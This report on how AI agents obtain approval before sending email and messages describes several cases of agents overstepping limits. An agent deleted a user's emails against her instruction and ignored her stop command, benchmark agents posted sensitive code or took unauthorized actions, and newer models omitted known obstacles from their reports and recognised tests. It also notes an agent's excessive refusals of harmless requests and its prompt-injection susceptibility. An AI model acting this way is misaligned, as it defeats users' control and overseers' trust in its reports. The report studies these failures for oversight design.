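# Confirmation before sending: how AI agents get approval to email, message, post and call

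## What a send confirmation is

A send confirmation is a pause in which a person must approve a particular message before an AI agent sends it. The message may be an email, a chat message or a public post. The person usually sees a small panel with the proposed text and buttons to approve, edit or reject it. Designers add the pause because agents now write from a person's account and in that person's name, and because a message is hard to take back once delivered.

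In this report, an agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, including sending messages. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of the wider term. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and looked for four properties instead of choosing a definition. Each system had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps, handle loosely worded instructions and change something outside the conversation. The last property makes confirmation necessary, because an agent can email an apology itself, whereas a chatbot only writes the text for the user to send.

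### How an agent sends a message

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in the tool's inputs. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers from the company behind ChatGPT, breaks the exchange into five steps:

1. The application gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools.
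2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the code for that tool.
4. The application passes the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its answer, or makes further tool calls.

One of the guide's examples is a tool named send_email, which takes an address and a body. When the model writes a call to send_email, nothing is sent until the application runs the code, so a send confirmation fits between steps 2 and 3. Ordinary software outside the model can hold the message at that point, whatever the model has written.

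A connector is a packaged set of such tools for one service. The Gmail connector for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has tools to search, read, draft, send, reply and forward. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support it. A connector's tool call carries the recipient and the text in separate, labelled fields, so software can detect that the agent is about to send something. It can then display the payload, which is the exact data that will be sent: recipients, channel, text, attachments and account.

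The other way to send is through a web browser. The agent looks at screenshots of the mail site and types and clicks as a person would, as the agent in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) did. This works on sites that have no connector, but there is no send_email call for the software to intercept. A click on "Send" may look much like a click on "Next", so confirmation depends more on a model recognising what the next click will do.

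### One email from request to delivery

Suppose a project manager types, "Tell Daniel the supplier meeting has moved to Thursday at three, and attach the new agenda." This request can go wrong because the address book may list two Daniels and the folder may contain two recent agendas.

The agent normally searches the mailbox and reads the earlier thread without asking. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, the Gmail connector's reading tools start on "Always allow", while the tools that write or delete start on "Needs approval" (the remaining option is "Block"). Reading is also risky, because an email in the thread may contain text that an outsider wrote to steer the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection.

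Next, the agent writes a draft, which may give the wrong day or promise something the manager never offered. The agent then turns the draft into a tool call, which may differ from what it described in the chat. The call may reply to everyone on the thread, attach last month's agenda or send from the manager's private account.

At this point the software must determine whether this message needs approval. If it does, the manager sees an approval card, an on-screen panel that shows the proposed message and asks for a decision. If a rule wrongly classes the email as routine, it is sent without her seeing it. A card can also omit details, such as a copied-in recipient or the contents of the attachment, and she may press "approve" after reading only one line.

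*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) prints the activity log of a company's email agent going through these steps. The agent's settings required approval "after email is generated" from the person who had started the task. A language model read the progress records and judged that the email had been generated. The software then created an approval request and waited. The person answered "modify" and asked to change the event date to October 31, and the agent called the model to rewrite the email.

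In that log, a model judged that it was time to ask, and it could have been wrong. A request for changes also produces a new draft that nobody has read. The person has approved the correction but not the resulting email, so a careful design would ask again.

Delivery is the last step. The software runs the tool call, and the payload should be identical to what the card showed. If the connection fails halfway, the agent may try again and send the email twice.

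### From draft only to send and report

Designers can choose how involved a person is in sending each message, and there are several levels. The person is most involved in a draft-only setup, where the agent writes the message and the person opens the mail program and sends it. The Gmail connector allows this, since the user can leave the draft in the mailbox and send it from there. At the next level, the agent asks for a send confirmation for every message. Both are forms of draft-then-approve, a workflow in which the agent writes and a person reviews, edits and releases each message.

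An agent that asks for approval on only some messages has to sort them into send tiers, which are groups of messages that share one rule, such as send freely, ask first or never send. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for evaluating agent actions in general. Rules that forbid an action come first, then rules that allow it, and a person decides anything that neither set covers. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if wrong. A user can widen the "send freely" tier with a standing permission, which is approval given in advance for a class of future messages.

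An automated check, which is a model or program, can decide for the person whether some actions may proceed. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies or forwards. In Auto mode, it can do so without asking unless a check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions, and directs people who want to decide for themselves to a manual mode or, where available, an "Always ask" setting.

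In a looser arrangement, the agent waits before sending, which gives the person an undo window in which to cancel. In the loosest, the agent sends and then reports what it sent.

Engineers described much the same range decades before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Levels 4 to 7 fit messages closely. At level 4, the computer selects an action and the person decides whether to carry it out, which is draft only. At level 5, the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6, it announces the action and allows a limited time for a veto. At level 7, it acts and then tells the person.

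Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the person does nothing. If the project manager is in a meeting when the card appears, an agent at level 5 holds the email, while an agent at level 6 sends it.

Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were a reply to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and that they were never meant as design guidance in the original paper. Each level describes a single action, so "ask for some", a policy that assigns different levels to different messages, has no level of its own.

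*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a newer scale based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user. This is separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action still has low autonomy. The five roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs approval for a consequential action. This role is closest to asking for approval of some messages. The observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, which corresponds to send and report. An undo window falls between these two roles because the user can stop a single message, which an observer cannot do, but the agent does not wait for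 approval. The paper leaves open two problems with the approver role. Users may approve actions carelessly, and the agent may be unable to tell which actions are consequential enough to raise.

Products often occupy several of these positions at once. Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and six business platforms whose finished agents could run with nobody involved after a trigger such as a new email. The agents from HubSpot, a maker of sales and marketing software, require approval by default when a user sets them up, but can act without it in workflows that start automatically. The researchers relied on public documentation up to the end of 2025 and did not test how the agents behaved.

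### Four measures

Whether confirmation works depends on which part of it you mean. Suppose a consultant's agent may write freely to colleagues but must ask before writing to a client. In one week it drafts 50 client emails, asks about 40 and sends the other 10 without asking. The consultant rejects 2 of the 40, edits 8 and sends 30 as drafted.

Five of the 50 emails quote a wrong price. Four are among the 40 she sees; she rejects one, corrects one and lets two through. The fifth is among the 10 she never sees.

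| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall | Share of actions requiring a question on which the agent does ask | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Approval rate | Share of approval requests that people accept | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Unchanged-send rate | Share of AI drafts that people send without editing | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Catch rate | Share of bad messages that a reviewer stops or corrects | 2 of 4 (50%) |

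Confirmation recall measures the agent and the software around it, while catch rate measures the reviewer, who may be a person or an automated check. The client's protection depends on both. The confirmation process stopped two of the five wrong prices, or 40%, which is the confirmation recall of 80% multiplied by the catch rate of 50%. Multiplying works here only because bad emails were equally common, one in ten, among those the agent asked about and those it did not. If an agent failed to ask about the riskiest messages, it would protect clients less than this calculation suggests.

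If the consultant stops reading and presses "approve" 40 times, her approval rate and unchanged-send rate both rise to 100%, her catch rate falls to zero, and confirmation recall stays the same. A careful reader with a flawless agent would also approve everything unchanged, so a high approval rate can mean either good drafts or an inattentive reviewer. That makes it a poor guide to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval requests, most of them harmless. Companies can count approvals and edits from their own logs, but to calculate a catch rate, someone has to know which messages were bad. One way to do this is to show the reviewer a planted error, a mistake inserted on purpose.

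### What a confirmation is for

People use send confirmations to catch mistakes, prevent misuse and establish who is responsible for the message. A design that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly.

Catching a mistake requires knowledge the agent lacks. The project manager may be the only person who knows that the supplier asked for three o'clock, not two, so the confirmation card has to reach her, and she needs enough time and enough of the thread to notice the error.

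Misuse is a different problem, because she never wanted the message sent. An instruction hidden in an incoming email might lead the agent to forward a contract to a stranger. She needs no special knowledge to refuse that, but she has to be asked even when an attacker is steering the model. Confirmation is safer if software outside the model enforces the pause and the card displays the payload itself, not the model's summary. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that applications show the user a tool's inputs before the call, to prevent malicious and accidental data leaks, and that a person always be able to refuse the call. It leaves the form of the interface to developers. These safeguards don't help when the user misuses the agent, for instance to send spam, because the spammer is also the person who approves.

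Establishing who is responsible for a message depends partly on records. A companion report in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists uncertainty about which agent acted, or on whose authority, as one hazard of agents, and names logs of delegated authority as a remedy. It separately calls for approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for designs that protect real review against automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes.

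The separation is sensible because clicking can make someone responsible for a message they haven't reviewed. The consultant is logged as having approved the wrong price whether or not she read it. An employer who mainly wants a name on file might accept a confirmation step that catches no mistakes, and the employee would take the blame.

When an agent sends under a standing permission, no one has approved the particular message, and responsibility has to rest with whoever set the rule. That may not be the person whose name is on the email. On Anthropic's plans for organisations, the account's owners decide whether members may let Claude send without asking each time. The recipient will rarely know any of this. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in their index had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.

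## From suggested replies to messages sent automatically

In November 2015 Google launched Smart Reply in Inbox, an email app that it closed in 2019. It showed three short replies below an incoming email, and the user could tap one and then tap "send". The software wrote the whole message, but the user still decided whether to answer, what to say and when to send it. Later products automated more of those decisions, and the general agents released in January 2025 could automate all of them.

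### Smart Reply

Smart Reply first checked whether an incoming email warranted suggestions. A neural network estimated how likely the user was to answer it from a phone, according to *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016). The system suggested nothing for promotions and automatic updates, which need no reply, or for emails with sensitive topics or open-ended questions, which need more than a short reply. About 11% of messages got suggestions.

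A second network then ranked possible replies, but only from a fixed list, because it had learned from real emails, which include lines like "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". To build the list, the engineers collected the most common sentences across many users' mail. Software grouped these by intent, and human raters checked the groups.

The last step picked three replies that differed in meaning. According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype would suggest meeting tomorrow in three wordings. It also suggested "I love you" in reply to almost anything, because people write that so often.

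The finished version showed at most one reply per intent. It also corrected for the network's strong tendency to suggest agreeing. If the top two replies included a yes and the top three contained no refusal, the software replaced the third with a refusal. For an email asking the user to join tomorrow's meeting, it offered "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and an apology for being unable to come. It evidently counted the first two as different intents. When the engineers turned off these rules and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click rate fell by about 7.5%.

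In 2016, Smart Reply helped write 10% of the replies people sent from Inbox on their phones. *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail* (Bullock, 2017) put the share at 12%. Both figures cover only Inbox, an app that no longer exists. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) mistakenly applies the 12% to all Gmail messages and so arrives at 6.7 billion AI-written emails a day.

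Google built a more efficient version when it brought the feature to Gmail in 2017, and later moved to longer replies. Google's *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) introduced detailed replies written by Gemini, its AI model. Suggested Replies, which followed in January 2026, imitate the user's style, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. Raters can't check such text in advance, so only the user who taps it could have read it before it is sent.

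### Smart Compose

Smart Compose left more of the writing to the user. It suggested how to finish the current sentence, and the user could accept the suggestion or keep typing. It showed only its best suggestion, and only when the model's confidence passed a threshold (Chen, Lee and colleagues, *Gmail Smart Compose*, 2019).

Smart Compose could suggest open-ended text, not just phrases from an approved list, so the engineers had to filter its suggestions. In one test, the model followed a sentence about meeting an investor with "Did you want to meet him", but used "her" when the sentence was about a nurse. In response, the engineers removed every suggestion with a gendered pronoun.

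In 2019 the system saved users more than a billion characters of typing a week. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users, so the average saving was less than one character per user per week.

The researchers also compared suggestions with what writers had typed. One-word suggestions matched about 85% of the time, while five-word suggestions matched 32% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. A suggestion that doesn't match may still be good, but someone who accepts it sends different words from the ones they would have typed.

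Gmail still offered Smart Compose in May 2025, according to Android Authority's *Gmail's new tools help you reply smarter and schedule faster* (2025). By then Gmail also had Help Me Write, which drafts a whole email from a prompt. Fortune (2026) reported an internal Google figure that 70% of Help Me Write users at business customers took Gemini's suggestion. Because this is a share of users rather than emails, it doesn't show how often people sent drafts unchanged.

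### Reading the message back

Voice assistants let people send messages without looking at a screen, so users had to confirm by ear. According to Google's support page for drivers, *Send and receive messages*, the driver says the message, the assistant repeats it and asks whether to send it, and the driver can send, cancel or change it. 9to5Google says Google Assistant has worked much like this in cars for years.

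The driver had chosen the recipient and the words, so this read-back was mostly a check that the assistant had recognized both correctly. Google planned to start replacing Assistant with Gemini on Android phones on September 4, 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (2026). Gemini can help word a message instead of transcribing exactly what the driver says. The driver may therefore hear sentences they never spoke and have to judge them while driving, which is harder than checking their own words.

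Apple began to let users skip having Siri read messages back before sending them. *Announce calls, messages, and more with Siri on iPhone*, from Apple's iOS 15 guide, describes a "Reply Without Confirmation" setting for answering messages that Siri has announced. iOS 16 added "Automatically Send Messages", which also covers new messages. MacRumors recommended it for long conversations, where confirming each message "can be a nuisance".

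Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still includes the setting that lets Siri send messages without asking first. Siri asks by default, as Rees notes in *Send Text Messages via Siri Automatically without Confirmation* (2026), so users have to turn the setting on themselves. Doing so gives Siri a very broad standing permission. The guide mentions no exceptions for particular recipients or subjects, so Siri sends a text to an employer without confirmation, just as it would a text to a friend.

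### Suggesting and answering in customer service

In customer service, software can suggest an answer for an employee to send, or it can answer the customer directly. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, does both. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Taobao combines the two in chats about returns, refunds and other problems with orders. Taobao received about 400,000 such requests a day.

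A chatbot answers the customer first, without an employee's approval. It looks up the customer's order and proposes a solution from a predefined set of actions. If the chatbot fails, the customer can reach an employee in the same chat window. That employee may have a newer assistant, which Alibaba developed in 2023. It diagnoses the problem and drafts a message proposing a solution. The employee can use, change or ignore the draft.

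So Taobao used both direct answers and suggestions. The company let software answer alone where it could only choose from a list, and kept a person in charge where it could write freely. Employees no longer see the cases that the chatbot resolves.

To test the newer assistant, Alibaba gave it to a randomly chosen group of employees. These employees identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received better ratings. But the assistant had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, so it apparently didn't help employees solve more problems.

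The employees who had the best ratings before the experiment got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back for more help. Employees on Taobao handle several chats at once, and these top performers spent longer away from a chat when they used the assistant in it. The researchers think the assistant disrupted an effective routine.

Customers changed their behavior too, writing shorter and simpler messages, uploading fewer pictures and sending more brief replies of agreement. This may give the employee less information for judging whether a suggested answer is right.

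### What suggestions do to a conversation

Hohenstein's group studied both sides of a conversation in two randomised experiments. In the first, 219 pairs of paid online workers discussed a policy issue in a chat app. The researchers randomly decided, separately for each person, whether Google's suggested replies were available. Participants could not see which of their partner's messages were suggestions.

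Suggested replies made up 14.3% of the messages, and people with access to them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. Hohenstein and colleagues used the random assignment of access to separate the effect of using suggestions from differences between the people who use them and those who don't. They estimated that greater use led partners to rate the user as more cooperative and to feel closer to that user.

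By contrast, the more a participant suspected their partner of using suggestions, the less cooperative and more dominant they rated that partner, whatever the partner had actually done. Participants were poor at detecting actual use (the correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22), so someone who types every word may still be judged less favorably for AI they never used. This part of the finding is a correlation, though, and people may suspect AI because they already dislike a partner.

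The second experiment tested whether the tone of suggestions carries over into a conversation. Each of 291 pairs got Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative suggestions or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions or Google's, but the differences almost vanished when the researchers excluded the suggested messages. The first experiment, however, had found some carryover, because people whose partners used more suggestions also wrote more positively in their own words.

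These conversations lasted about seven minutes and used short suggested replies, and they may not predict how a client reacts to a long email from an agent. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and well-being, contrasts these live experiments with studies of hypothetical scenarios, in which people often find messages less authentic when they believe AI was involved. The review links that reaction less to AI itself than to the impression that the sender has handed off a personal effort. It also describes an experiment in which participants blamed the AI when a conversation went badly, so a sender may escape some of the blame for a message they chose to send.

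### Whether choosing a reply counts as reviewing it

Choosing one of these suggested replies is very close to reviewing it. The reply is short enough to read at a glance and comes from a checked list. To choose "Yes, I can" over an apology, the user also has to consider whether they are free, which the software doesn't know. Requiring one of the suggestions to be a refusal is important because the user would have nothing to decide if all three meant yes.

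Usage figures can't show how carefully people choose. Kannan and colleagues found that 45% of the replies people used came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. They took this as evidence that variety was useful, since the third position usually held the contrasting reply. But the same pattern could arise if many users tapped the first reply that looked acceptable. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to plant errors, such as a set of three unsuitable replies, and the Smart Reply evaluation had no such test.

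Some people barely choose their replies. Hohenstein's group excluded six pairs from the first experiment because more than 75% of their messages were suggestions they had clicked on. Those participants were paid to complete a task, so they may have cared less than someone writing to a colleague.

When suggested replies are longer, users can choose one without reviewing it properly. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison by Fu and colleagues of suggested sentences and suggested emails. Users acted as editors and worked faster with whole emails, whereas with sentences they felt a greater sense of agency and produced more original text. Editing a whole email allows a user to review it well, but only if they read it. Google (2025) says Gmail users hover over a contextual reply for a quick preview, select the one that feels right, and then edit it or send it immediately.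 A longer reply may contain a date or a promise, and a user can pick the one with the right tone without checking either.

Approving text in small pieces does not fully solve this. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), a writing assistant offered continuations whenever a participant paused, and participants accepted them one word at a time. The assistant's opinions still influenced the participants' own views, so their approval of each word was no longer an independent check.

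Screen design also determines whether users can review a reply before it is sent. Smart Reply's launch post described two taps, one to select the reply and one to send it. Google's support page tells drivers using a car display to tap a suggested reply to send it, and mentions a read-back only for spoken replies, so choosing a suggested reply is the only confirmation.

Earlier systems did not choose the recipient. Smart Reply answered whoever had written, Siri texted the contact the user named, and Taobao's chatbot replied to the customer who had opened the chat. Google Duplex phoned businesses to make bookings that the user had requested. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, could open a mail site and fill in the address as well as the text, so a user who reviewed only the wording could miss a wrong address.

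## How an agent comes to stop and ask before sending

Operator could fill in an entire email by itself, so OpenAI had to make it stop before it clicked "Send". Developers can train or instruct a model to ask the user first (a trained confirmation), or have the software around the model hold the send call until a decision arrives (an enforced confirmation). A trained confirmation can cover anything the model recognises as risky, even a button on an unfamiliar website. An enforced confirmation covers only the calls that the software can detect, but it still works if the model fails to ask.

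### Training the model to ask

A trained confirmation depends almost entirely on the model. When a browser agent recognises that its next click will send an email, it asks in the chat whether to send it and ends its turn instead of clicking. When the user answers, the model has to judge whether the answer means yes, and click only if it does.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on its browser agent, gives an example in which a user tells Operator to send someone an email requesting a password reset. Operator drafts the email, which the user has not yet seen, and then asks, "Would you like me to send it?"

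OpenAI decided when Operator should ask the user before acting by considering how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. The actions that required approval included sending email, making purchases and deleting calendar events. Operator was meant to refuse some riskier tasks, such as trading stocks, even if the user approved.

OpenAI now also trains its models to follow written confirmation policies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model follows a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions and a second policy that an application's developer can write. OpenAI ranks instructions by who wrote them, so a user's request should not override the developer's policy. A recruiting company, for example, could tell its agent to ask before writing to a candidate but to send interview reminders without asking.

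With a written policy, OpenAI can update its own rules quickly when it finds a problem, and developers can adjust how often the agent asks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one such update for dots, a line of always-on agents that follow up by email, text message and Slack. Early testing showed that dots needed to handle sensitive disclosures and confirmations better. OpenAI revised the policy, which reduced these problems in the scenarios it retested, including some with an instruction never to ask for permission.

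But the model has to read the policy and apply it correctly each time, and an attacker who gains control of the model may get it to skip asking for confirmation. When OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios, the unprotected model was susceptible in 62% of the scenarios. Written instructions alone reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%.

Newer models are much harder to attack. OpenAI delivered 50,000 simulated emails to dots, including 16,600 attacks written by a model that had been given the confirmation policy. None of the attacks succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, dots often withheld risky actions and notified or asked the user.

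### Holding the call in software

Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop*, a developer guide from the French AI company, describes an enforced confirmation:

1. The developer lists the tools that need approval in a setting called requires_confirmation.
2. The model writes a call to one of those tools.
3. Mistral's software does not run the tool. It returns the call to the developer's application with the status "pending", the tool's name and its inputs.
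4. The application shows the call to the user and collects a decision.
5. The application sends back "allow" or "deny".
6. After "allow", the tool runs and the model receives the result. After "deny", the tool does not run and the model answers without it.

Nothing the model writes can skip step 3. The wait can be long, because the application can save the pending call and resume when the approval arrives in a separate request. Other tools may already have run before the user answers. Suppose an agent moves a meeting in the calendar and then asks to email the guests. If the user denies the email, the meeting stays moved but the guests aren't told.

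Several tool calls can await approval at once. The application can return the decisions separately or together, so a developer can easily add an "approve all" button.

Mistral's `requires_confirmation` setting works by tool name, so if the same tool emails colleagues and clients, it pauses both kinds of email. Either a user or the developer's system can answer a confirmation request, so a developer who wants to treat the two differently can have the application answer some requests itself. The setting therefore guarantees a decision before an email is sent, but not necessarily by a person.

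Confirmation recall should be close to 100% for the tools on the list, though the agent will ask some needless questions. A tool that the developer leaves off the list runs without a pause. One of Mistral's examples requires approval for searching a Gmail account. If a developer copied it without adding the sending tool to the list, the agent would pause before searching for an email but not before sending one.

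An application can use both mechanisms. It might enforce a pause on every connector that sends messages and rely on the model to ask before sending through a browser, where there is no send call to hold.

### What Operator got wrong, and how often it asked

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were hard to reverse or possibly severe:

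- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed email labels in bulk, in two separate cases.
- It set a medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

Only one of these five errors was in a message the agent sent. OpenAI does not say how many of the 100 tasks involved sending anything, so the test doesn't give an error rate for emails. It does show why the agent should ask about the finished email, not just the plan to write one. A user can approve the plan before the agent picks the wrong address.

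OpenAI then tested the version with safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it.

The company also says that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it calculated this. If mistakes were equally common whether or not Operator asked, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes shown to them for a recall of 92% to produce a 90% reduction (0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90). If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%. So the 90% figure seems to depend on users being very attentive.

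OpenAI added watch mode for email services and other sites where mistakes could be more serious. It paused Operator when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after returning. ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, turned on watch mode for the rest of the task once it was logged in to an email or bank account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

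Watch mode gives the user a chance to stop an email that the agent is about to send without asking. But the user has to watch the agent work, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating the task. The software also can't detect whether a user who is still on the page is paying attention.

### Confirmation recall since 2025

OpenAI has continued to measure how often its models ask, and since July 2025 it has reported high-stakes messages separately.

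| Model | Reported in | High-stakes communication | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | Not reported | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | July 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | July 2026 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | July 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 99% | 93% |

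General recall has barely changed even though the models have become far more capable, but the scores are not strictly comparable. In the July 2025 results, the original Operator scored 90.8% and a version built on the newer o3 model scored 92.1%.

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT agent's 91.0% is an underestimate, because the agent had confirmed correctly in a large fraction of the recorded failures. OpenAI doesn't say how large.

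Taken at face value, GPT-5.6 Sol's general recall score of 0.93 means that the agent fails to ask in 7% of the cases where it should. If a user's agent takes 200 actions that need approval in a month, it takes about 14 of them without asking. At the high-stakes score of 0.99, it would be about two. Over ten actions at 0.93, the chance of at least one miss is 52% if the misses are independent. In practice they may cluster, with an agent reliably asking before it sends an email but regularly failing to ask before it posts a comment in a shared document.

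OpenAI doesn't define a high-stakes communication in these results, so it isn't always clear which score applies. A resignation letter presumably qualifies, but an ordinary email that gives a client the wrong delivery date may not, in which case the lower score applies.

### Needless questions and inattentive users

An agent that asked before every click would score 100% on confirmation recall. To catch this, a test also has to count unnecessary questions. The confirmation results for Operator, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.6 don't include that count.

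Operator scored 55% on OpenAI's test of whether it avoids refusing harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. Without that test, Operator's high refusal rate for harmful requests would have looked like an unqualified success. Its confirmation score has no similar check for how often it asks unnecessarily.

Some evidence suggests that newer models ask more questions. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. This can make it stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. These questions are mostly about how to do the task, not whether to send something, but they also interrupt the user.

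The recall tests do not involve human reviewers either, so they don't show how many errors an inattentive user would let through.

### From counting questions to counting bad outcomes

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI measured how often an agent did something it shouldn't have in simulated workplace applications, including email, messaging and sales software. Every task could be completed safely, but the tests included deliberate traps, such as ambiguous instructions and files that were easy to confuse. OpenAI ran each model with and without the written confirmation policy that users get by default.

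| Model | Unauthorized external communication: no policy | With policy | Any bad outcome: no policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy helped the GPT-5.6 models considerably. It worked best for purchases, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Its rate of unauthorized external communication fell by only about a third. It may be harder to tell whether a message is authorized than whether a payment is, because a message's authorization can depend on who receives it and what it reveals.

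The policy made little difference for GPT-6 Astra because the model already made few of these mistakes. Without a policy, it sent fewer unauthorized messages than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. So better training prevented more unauthorized messages than the written policy did, at least in this test.

GPT-5.6 Sol asked before 99% of high-stakes communications in one test, but sent unauthorized messages in 8.4% of cases in the workplace tests. Those tests were built to cause mistakes, so the 8.4% isn't a forecast for everyday use. But an agent that asks before sending messages it identifies as risky can still fail to identify some risky messages.

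OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions could undermine a confirmation even if the agent always asked for one. For example, a user deciding whether to send a summary of a contract needs to know if the agent couldn't open two of the contract's pages.

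OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested. If a model is more careful during a test than in normal use, its scores will overstate how careful it is. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

Trained behavior can also get worse from one version to the next. According to Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026), OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release the model because it had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. A company that relies on a model trained to ask before sending would need to retest that behavior with every new model.

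### When the rule exists only in the conversation

Users often add a confirmation rule themselves by typing something like "ask me first". On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway.

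SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes Yue's posts on X about the incident. She told the agent to stop, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the rule apparently disappeared when the software condensed the conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents condense the earlier parts of a long task, and the condensed version may omit an instruction.

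When Yue later asked the agent about the rule, it replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This reply doesn't establish what went wrong, because her question reminded the agent of the rule, and a model can write a plausible confession without any record of why it acted.

The agent deleted emails rather than sending them, but a rule against sending would have been just as vulnerable. If the software had required her approval for the delete tool, the first deletion would have waited for it, regardless of what had happened to her instruction. A test on a small inbox is also unlikely to reveal that a rule fails only when the conversation gets long.

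*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what a user has allowed. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counted as completing it and which actions the user had not authorized. In one task, the agent was allowed to consult a forum about a programming error. In the run they describe, it posted a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, then gave the user the correct fix.

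They ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three software frameworks, 6,864 runs in total. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, depending on the setup. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

The researchers deliberately left out access controls that would have blocked the unauthorized actions, so the 19.2% figure measures how well models keep to a user's limits when nothing enforces them. It isn't an estimate for everyday use, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The figure also covers many kinds of action besides sending messages.

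In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A safeguard that detects only attacks would miss many of these cases.

Each agent could also contact a simulated user, who refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted this user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they didn't. If these two groups cover all the runs, agents consulted the user in about a third of them.

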